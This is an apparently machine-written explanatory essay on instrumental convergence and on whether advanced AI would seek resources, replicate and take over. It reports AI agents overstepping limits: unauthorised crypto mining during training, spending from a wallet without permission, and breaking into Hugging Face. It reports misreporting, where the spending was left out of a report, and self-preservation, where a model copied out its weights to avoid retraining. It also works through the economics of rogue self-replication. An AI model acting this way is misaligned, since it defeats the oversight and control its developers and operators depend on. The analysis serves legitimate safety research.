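Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including to protect themselves and to acquire resources. He defined these as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea but found the word "drive" misleading, because people with many different goals have good reason to fill in a tax return without having a drive to do so.

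The argument begins with the assumption that an AI system is an agent, meaning that it predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the action that best serves its final goal. A program that only answers questions may not fit this description.

The argument also relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If this is true, a system will not start to care about human welfare just because it becomes more intelligent. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

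Resources must also be useful for most goals. Bostrom thinks they are because mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Even an agent that cared only about one planet could use material from elsewhere to defend that planet, or to build computers that worked out how to run it better.

Finally, the resources must be worth more to the agent than what it gives up to get them. Bostrom expects this to be true of a superintelligence with no rivals, because one self-copying probe could start settling much of the universe. But gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or has equally powerful competitors, especially if those competitors already own everything within reach. Today's AI systems are much closer to these exceptions, since people own the chips and power stations the systems would need.

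### A region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of its scores for all of them:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. It can still take resources from that region and use them elsewhere. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that may need resources to start but returns them all and produces more, like a solar farm that generates more energy than it took to build.

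In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose it gets a point for every 1 in region A, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to region B, where people live, which starts as 0110. If it leaves B alone, the most it can score is 2, by burning two bits of A to change the other two. If it burns all four bits of B, it can change every bit of A and score 4, so its best plan destroys the region where people live.

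Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result about an agent that is indifferent to what happens in region B. If the agent can gain enough resources from B, after subtracting what it uses there, to beat its best score without B, then every optimal plan takes resources from B. The same is true if the agent cares slightly about B. If the best and worst states of B differ by half a point in its score, and resources from B would add two points elsewhere, it still takes them. An agent that cares a lot about B rearranges it to suit its own preferences, which may not match those of the people who live there.

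Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. The agent finds the best plan without effort and has no preferences about how it earns its points. The model also doesn't properly account for other agents who might fight back. It is most useful for answering the claim that AI would ignore people because there is far more energy elsewhere. An agent that can harvest both inhabited and uninhabited places will do so unless harvesting the inhabited ones takes more resources than it yields.

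### Counting goals in a decision graph

Suppose an agent has two options. It can let its operators shut it down for good, or it can stay on and spend the rest of time building bridges, proving theorems or growing wheat. We don't know its goal, so we give each of these four outcomes a random score between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest score, so the agent stays on for three quarters of randomly drawn goals, even though none of these goals values survival for its own sake.

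The scores don't have to be evenly spread. Any four different scores can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the highest score on the right. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use this kind of counting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to say what "most" goals favour. They prove that if one branch contains a copy of everything another branch offers, at least as many rearrangements of the scores favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

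They define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from it, averaged over possible goals. If each outcome's score is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for the shutdown and 3/4 for the hall. They apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where losing leads to a single final screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual scoring.

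The theorems apply to agents that always follow the best possible policy in finite environments they can observe completely. The results about shutdown also assume that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. Most importantly, the theorems concern an agent's options and do not directly cover energy or metal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an example in which most goals are better achieved without seeking power.

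Alexander Turner, the lead researcher, later added disclaimers to the paper. Turner now thinks that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and that treating a reward function as a system's goal is a mistake. During training, rewards strengthen whatever processes inside the system led to the rewarded action. The finished system need not be trying to get reward, so the share of reward functions that favour power is not the share of trained systems that would seek it.

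In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They find the same tendency in many decision procedures that can be directed towards different outcomes by changing their settings. That makes the result more relevant to real systems, but it still depends on counting possible settings, and training does not pick settings at random. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner criticises a wider set of arguments that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk").

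### The cost of getting resources

The philosopher Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail.

The fork shows how much such costs matter. Suppose that going right takes c points off whatever the agent finds there. With evenly drawn scores, the share of goals that favour going right is

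3/4 − c + c⁴/4

At a cost of 0.1 this is 65%. At 0.3 it is only 45%, so most goals now favour the shutdown.

One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which could be anything if the orthogonality thesis is true. An agent that loved calculating digits of pi might hate to stop and collect materials. I think this answer is only partly right. How much time and energy a plan uses is a physical fact, and any agent that needs them for its goal will count their use as a cost.

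Gallow also calculates what an agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires about how the world might go, including its own behaviour. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one brings it resources. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose that scores for outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The expected score of an act with one certain result also has standard deviation s, but for an act with four equally likely results it is only s/2, because high and low scores partly cancel out. An act whose expected score varies more is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Gathering resources does not obviously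 leave less to chance, and an agent that makes itself more intelligent may become less certain what it will do next.

Gallow finds that agents who make a series of choices also tend to protect their present desires and to favour acts that give them more choices later. The fork illustrates the second tendency. But Gallow does not equate having choices with having resources or power, and notes that someone with many choices may take longer to decide and may be resented by others.

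A commenter on an online forum objected that single choices are the wrong thing to examine, because agents gather resources to be in a better position later. Gallow replied to critics that they should direct their objections at the probability distribution over desires, and asked which one they would use instead. One candidate is a distribution over the goals people actually give machines, such as earning more money or scoring more points. These goals are usually simple and reward getting more of something, so they favour gathering resources more often than randomly drawn desires do.

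Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial defence of instrumental convergence. In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Money or energy might widen this range in every direction, by making the agent more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals would then almost certainly choose the more powerful position, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. This willingness to accept risk partly answers Gallow.

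But real choices seldom widen the range in every direction. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the others equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

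Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost every goal. It is much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

### Whether seeking power means taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even agents that seek power might never try to take over. Thorstad would find money useful for many things but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A prediction of catastrophe needs a much stronger premise than instrumental convergence, namely that agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

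People usually support this premise by arguing that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad accepts that some failures are likely, but points out that a system could value green tea slightly too much without being dangerous. Many of the clearest examples of such failures also come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about what agents would do, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently when pursuing a goal. But it does count against the old idea that a machine would take instructions too literally to understand what people mean.

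Thorstad also turns the counting argument against itself by replacing the shutdown in the fork with "Dreamland", a closed network of ten states in which the agent counts sheep in ten different ways. By the same method, 10/13 of random goals, or about 77%, now favour Dreamland over the hall with three doors. If that is correct, developers could make AI harmless by adding more ways to count sheep. If it is absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between the ways of counting sheep, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original 3/4 is in doubt as well.

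A defender could count only outcomes that differ in the outside world. Dreamland would then be a single outcome, and the hall would again offer more. But this assumes that the agent's goals concern the outside world. Thorstad and Gallow both argue that the case for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions of this kind. The assumption is reasonable for agents that companies build to get work done, though it doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

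Thorstad's remaining objection is that nothing shuffles an agent's values at random. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would turn that person into a criminal, but decent people avoid crime because their upbringing shaped their values. Training also shapes an AI system's goals, though imperfectly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have anything like random goals. But Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That probability can't be derived from the theorems because it depends on how training works, which is better studied by observing trained agents.

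### Satiable goals

An agent with a satiable goal gains little or nothing from resources beyond some modest amount, but it might still use them. In Bostrom's example, an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check that it had succeeded, and keep checking as long as it gave up nothing by doing so.

A small penalty for each check would be enough to stop the agent from checking indefinitely. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it has succeeded, success is worth one point, and each check finds and corrects nine tenths of the remaining errors. The first check raises the expected score by 0.09 points, the second by 0.009 and the third by 0.0009. If the agent loses 0.001 points for each check, it stops after two.

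Developers could make the use of resources count against the agent. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would limit its growth. Developers could also have an agent accept any plan that is good enough, instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this might not be safe, because one good enough plan could be to build a second, powerful AI without such limits.

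### Short-term goals and goals about conduct

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop new technology or hoard resources would only delay the delivery. At the fork between shutdown and an empty hall, an agent that cares only about its next step compares just those two outcomes, so a random goal is equally likely to favour either.

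An agent with a longer horizon has to weigh how soon it would benefit from acquiring resources. Binder's automated economy could grow at a rate of up to 0.59 a year once construction delays are included. An agent that discounted the future at a higher rate would do better to use its resources now than to invest them in such an economy. But discounting does not rule out expansion in the distant future. Bostrom points out that if an agent cares little about what a probe would gain it 100 million years from now, it also cares little about the resources it would use to launch one then, so its decision depends on the delay between the launch and the gain. Repeated short tasks can also give an agent a reason to acquire resources. For example, an agent that will deliver milk every day for years has a reason to want a van.

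Saving resources for later also makes more sense if the agent expects to keep its goal. Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to protect those desires, but the 2025 paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Some goals are about how to act, such as never taking property without the owner's consent. An agent with this goal would leave the property alone even if taking it would produce more of everything else it wanted. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh any advantage of having it. If we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers can aim for the aversion, but it is difficult to make it cover every route to power. An agent that refuses to steal might still talk people into handing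 over their property, and an agent trained to avoid power might see nothing wrong with renting more servers.

### Trade and waiting

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates as long as this gains it more than force would. They think we can reasonably expect cooperation only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Trade has a large advantage over force today because a chip factory is of little use without its engineers and suppliers. An AI system that drove them away would soon run out of replacement chips. Much of this advantage would disappear if robots could do all the work in the supply chain.

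An agent might also gain by waiting. Suppose it has a 30% chance of seizing some resources today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If there is an 80% chance that it will still be running then with the same goals, waiting gives it a 48% chance. An agent interested in distant galaxies could be very patient, since even a million years' delay would put very few of them out of reach. Good behaviour by an agent with poor odds is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if its odds improved. Rivals would make waiting less attractive, because another agent could take the resources first.

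### Valuing, seeking and seizing

Suppose an AI system has to produce ten billion doses of a vaccine. It values another filling line if the line would speed up the work, as extra resources would in many large projects. It seeks the line if it is willing to give up something for it, such as money or time, so it must expect to gain more than it gives up. It seizes the line if it takes control after the owner has refused.

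Gaining power does not always require taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting them, so everyone has absolute power in that situation. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

If an agent has no objection to force as such, it will attempt a seizure when

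p × S + (1 − p) × F > T

Here p is the chance of success, S is the value of succeeding, F is the value of failing, and T is the value of the best peaceful alternative, including trade and waiting. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent makes the attempt whenever p is greater than T.

Suppose two agents could each obtain 1% of all resources peacefully. One wants as many paperclips as possible, so this share gives it about 1% of the value it could get from all resources. It would try to seize the rest if its chance of success were above 1%. The other has a satiable goal and gets 99% of the value it could ever get from the same share, so it would need a chance above 99%. But if there were also a 20% chance that people would shut it down before it achieved anything, the value of its peaceful option would fall to about 79% of the maximum. It would then attempt a seizure with a 90% chance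 of success, which it would not have done without the risk of shutdown.

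## How much an AI system could acquire by itself

An AI system's chance of successfully seizing something depends partly on what it can already get without permission. Compute is the obvious first thing for a system acting on its own to acquire, because more compute can run more copies of it. It could rent chips with money it had earned or stolen, run on other people's computers without their knowledge, or divert chips inside the company that developed it.

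### When copies can pay for themselves

Suppose each copy of an AI model runs on one rented chip, earns w dollars a day and pays c dollars a day in rent. Starting another copy costs K dollars, which covers a deposit, new accounts and failed attempts. Hosting companies and police shut down a fraction d of the copies every day. If the copies spend all their profits on making more copies, their number grows at the daily rate

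g = (w − c) / K − d

The number of copies rises only if w is greater than c + d × K, so a copy must earn more than its own rent plus its share of the cost of replacing the copies that disappear.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent for a chip that can run a capable small model at $1 to $2 an hour. The starting rent in the table below comes from the middle of that range. All the other numbers are invented for illustration, including a K of $400:

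| Case | Income per hour | Rent per hour | Copies lost per day | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2.00 | $1.50 | 1% | Doubles in 35 days |
| Rent halves | $2.00 | $0.75 | 1% | Doubles in 11 days |
| Income rises by half | $3.00 | $1.50 | 1% | Doubles in 9 days |
| Both changes | $3.00 | $0.75 | 1% | Doubles in 5.5 days |
| Both changes, then competition | $0.80 | $0.75 | 1% | Halves in 99 days |
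| Only expensive hosts accept the copies | $2.00 | $1.90 | 1% | Halves in 173 days |
| More shutdowns | $2.00 | $1.50 | 5% | Halves in 35 days |

Growth is so sensitive to prices because profit is a small difference between two larger numbers, earnings and compute costs. Cheaper compute and higher earnings together raise the hourly profit from $0.50 to $2.25, or 4.5-fold, although neither number changes by more than a factor of two.

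Larger models need more chips at once. Air and colleagues price two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so a server with eight would cost $20 to $32 an hour. At a tenth of its peak speed, the server could run about 80 copies of a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, at 25 to 40 cents an hour each. But the full rent is due even if only one copy has paid work.

### What stops the growth

Competition is probably the strongest limit on what an unauthorised system could earn from honest work. When inference gets cheaper, lawful companies can also offer the same work for less, and customers have little reason to pay more to an anonymous seller. Income per copy then falls towards the cost of the compute. The system could keep a larger margin on work that lawful companies refuse, such as fraud, but there it would face the police and human criminals using similar models.

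The total amount of money available also sets a ceiling. If all the copies together can earn R dollars a day, however many there are, growth stops at

n = R / (c + d × K)

With the starting case's rent and losses, and total earnings of $100 million a year, the population levels off at about 6,850 copies.

An AI system would also have difficulty finding computers to run on. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that support themselves, notes that centralised cloud providers require human payment methods. It suggests a network in which chip owners rent directly to agents, which would pay in cryptocurrency from their own earnings. Such a network would make lawful agents more independent, but it could also remove an obstacle for unlawful ones.

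An agent that broke into other people's servers would pay no rent. In the starting case, its copies could multiply even if 10% of them disappeared every day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If the agent lost half its hijacked servers every ten days, it would still double its copies about every two weeks, until suitable servers ran out. Few servers on the open internet have chips that can run these models, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck.

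An AI model using expensive chips around the clock is also easier to notice than an ordinary intruder. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect. Air and colleagues are less confident, because large file transfers and busy chips are routine at companies that work with AI.

People might also launch such agents deliberately. A government or criminal group could supply the first servers and run copies at a loss for as long as they were useful.

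### Tests of replication

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks that test the skills an agent would need to do this. The tasks cover getting compute and money, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there. One task requires the agent to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another requires it to buy compute from a cloud provider.

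According to Air and colleagues, the best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so if the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 7% of the time would reach 50%.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at getting compute and money and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. A real attempt would have to complete all these stages in a row without being noticed. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than the real ones, and AISI's *5 key findings from our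 first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality, or would try to.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether AI agents could, when instructed to, break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, as did Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy launching the next attack without human help.

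The servers were deliberately easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. The Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of a Qwen model instead of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. To spread itself, a leading company's model would first have to get its weights out of the company.

Training a replacement would be a poor alternative to stealing the weights. Hintze trained a new network on text generated by a small language model of the same design, which had 0.6 billion weights and far less capability to transfer than a leading model. After about two days of work on a rented H200 chip, at a cost of $100 to $200, the new network had only about a third of the original model's advantage over random guessing on standard tests.

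AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies even as replication scores have risen. Anthropic originally treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards. It downgraded replication to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

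### Tests of earning money

Researchers know less about how much a copy could earn. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It started with about $1,000 and lost money, partly because it sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools lost money in far fewer weeks.

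Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it reached $844. But in some runs the model misunderstood a delivery or a fee and never recovered. Its average profit of $1,700 would rent a chip for 47 days at $1.50 an hour.

Both tests are old, and today's models would probably do much better. The tests also left out most of the difficulties an unauthorised business would face. The Project Vend shop had friendly customers and people to restock its shelves. A copy in hiding would have to find customers without revealing what it was, receive payments that no bank would knowingly handle, and compete with lawful businesses using the same models.

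### Compute and money that agents took

The clearest case of an agent taking compute comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, an Alibaba agent for programming and similar tasks. During training, ROME used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks did not require them. The developers began investigating after a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred at times when ROME was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

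The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards an agent for successful actions. Their account does not give the number of chips used, the amount mined or any evidence of what the agent would have done with the money. The case shows that an agent can start taking resources during training without being told to, but it is weak evidence that ROME was trying to expand. Mining on AI chips usually earns less than the chips cost to rent, so it is profitable only when someone else pays for them.

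In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that after failing to get free tokens, the model spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, but Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that the model also left the spending out of its report, which would make a more expensive theft harder to discover.

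Other agents have broken rules to get information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the solutions to a test. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) says that AI has already broken into other systems and out of containment, but that full escape is still hypothetical.

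### Ability and inclination

The replication tests measured ability, since the agents were instructed to replicate. GPT-5.4 still refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in 15% of all runs, compared with 33% of those it didn't refuse. Refusals are an unreliable protection because they depended on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone who has a model's weights can train them away.

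AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025, but models have tried when researchers put them under particular pressures. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

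An agent might also take compute without any wish to survive or spread. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that companies train models to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have. An agent with that habit could take extra chips because its task was hard. This explanation fits the OpenAI wallet case well but ROME less well, because mining did not help ROME with its task.

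### Outside a company and inside one

The 6,850 copies in the example would each use one A100, a chip about a third as fast as an H100. Together they would have the computing power of roughly 2,200 H100s, about 2% of xAI's Colossus cluster when it opened. Even if they earned $1 billion a year, they would have only about a fifth of that cluster's compute and 0.1% of the world's AI compute. A criminal population of this size could do serious damage, but it would have far less compute than a leading AI company for research or running large numbers of advanced models.

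Inside such a company, a system's weights would already be in place, and it would not have to pay rent or find hosts. One percent of the power of the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus could run 1,000 eight-chip servers. These servers would have more and faster chips than the whole outside population. Diverting a small amount of computing power might also look like ordinary research. In the ROME case, the first warning came from a firewall rather than from the training measurements.

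The main advantage to an AI system of running outside its developer's servers is that no single owner can switch off all the copies. The developer can cut power to its own servers once it knows something is wrong, so a system running there would have to stay hidden or make the developer unwilling to act.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger of rogue deployments, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security measures. The companies could redact information and could have withdrawn without public notice, but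 METR says the redactions did not affect its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

The larger risk is therefore probably inside AI companies, where a system could gain more compute from a small lapse in supervision than from a successful criminal business outside. The two routes could also combine if an internal system used its access to send its weights outside the company. METR's conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

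## Whether competition for resources would leave room for humans

A superintelligence that controlled most of the world's industry would use land, energy and materials that people also need. People might die out, or they might survive but lose any say over what happened to them or to the world. They might also keep their rights but earn too little to pay for food and land. These outcomes rest on different arguments, and the argument for extinction needs the most assumptions.

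### Death as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them without any hostility. It could use the energy in living things. Soares estimates roughly, from memory, that burning everything alive on a square metre releases as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. He also expects such an AI to collect the Sun's whole output, which would freeze the Earth. Finally, people who survived might build a second superintelligence, and he thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against that.

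Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The central points in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

A common objection is that the Solar System is big enough for everyone. Yudkowsky answers it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the Earth's share is

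πR² / (4πd²) = (R / 2d)²

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, given by R²/(4d²), where R is the Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres). Yudkowsky compares leaving that much sunlight for the Earth with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to pay. An AI with a goal that can be fully met might need only a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky expects developers to regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one.

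In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. Others replied that Arnault chooses the causes, and Yudkowsky had already argued that someone who gave away $77 at a time at random would run out of money long before reaching any particular cause. But people would only be asking to keep something they already have, which may be easier to grant than a gift. Both sides can therefore point to the same tiny fraction. An AI that cares about people would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, but one that doesn't would get nothing in return for the loss.

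### What sparing people would cost

Yudkowsky agrees that people need very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This covers only the energy their bodies use, and growing their food takes much more sunlight because farms capture very little of what falls on them.

Sparing people would also delay an AI's expansion. At first, all of its factories would be on Earth. Waste heat already adds noticeably to warming in some large, dense cities, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), and explosive industrial growth would soon warm the whole planet dangerously. To keep the Earth habitable, an AI would have to slow its growth or move its industry into space sooner than it otherwise would.

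Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, guessed in a reply to Soares's post that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks that moving people into shelters would probably take less than a month. The AI could then boil the oceans. Greenblatt added in the comments that leaving the Earth intact and building in space instead would probably delay the AI by less than a year.

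| What the AI gives up | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for people's bodies | 0.8 terawatts | 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output |
| Energy people use today | 20 terawatts | 5 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output |
| One month of expansion | A quarter of a galaxy | 2 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe |
| One year of expansion | Three galaxies | 2 × 10^-10 of the reachable universe |

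An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible would lose far more by delaying its expansion than by leaving the Sun to humans. The Sun supplies only about one part in 10^20 of the starlight within reach, so the AI would lose less than a billionth as much by giving up the whole Sun permanently as by waiting a month to expand.

These shares assume a patient AI. An AI that discounted the future at 10% a year would lose about 0.8% of everything it hoped for if it waited a month, which is hundreds of millions of times the patient AI's loss. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and would be more willing to accept a deal.

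### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment. Christiano also expects AI preferences to form messily, which makes it hard to be confident that an AI would have no concern at all for the civilisation that built it.

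A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans would not therefore give them a small share of resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

The outcome depends on whether the AI has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the last. Suppose every galaxy is worth the same to it. It will then accept a year's delay only if it values people's survival at more than three galaxies, or hundreds of billions of stars. Now suppose that its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, R. Giving up a small fraction f costs it

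ln R − ln(R × (1 − f)) ≈ f

A year's delay is equally bad for the AI however many resources it has. The AI will accept the delay if it values people's survival at more than 2 × 10^-10, on a scale where having 2.7 times the resources is worth 1.

Greenblatt replied that the relevant kind of concern is a willingness to give up a small share of resources even after learning how much could be done with it. Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Critics answered that this reluctance may be a human quirk. Neither side can settle the question from the size of the universe, because the answer depends on what preferences training produces.

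An AI's concern for humans would also have to be of the right kind. The book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, imagines an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever, or keep only digital copies of people's brains. Because some of these outcomes would leave people alive, the examples are better evidence for loss of control than for extinction.

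People's treatment of animals is a less comforting precedent than Christiano's examples. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) includes the point that humanity spends more than a millionth of its resources on animal welfare but far more on raising animals for food. It also includes the argument that competition would gradually eliminate weak concern for people. If AI systems build their own successors, those best at seizing resources will become more common, and any habit that slows them down will tend to disappear. This might not happen if one AI got far ahead, or if the AIs agreed early on to stop competing.

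### Trade, bargaining and war

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone rewarded it for doing so. The reward could come from aliens it expected to meet. Christiano also suggests that people who had kept control in other circumstances could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. Suppose the reward was 1% of the reachable universe and being kind delayed the AI by a year. The AI should then be kind if it thought there was more than a one in 50 million chance that it was in such a simulation.

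But if such small chances matter, so does the chance that some buyers might prefer people frozen for study, or pay for something else entirely, as readers of Greenblatt's notes pointed out. Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that trade would make sparing people worthwhile, provided the AI cares about deals with parties it cannot contact and nobody outbids those parties, which is high for an estimate that depends on what unknown aliens want.

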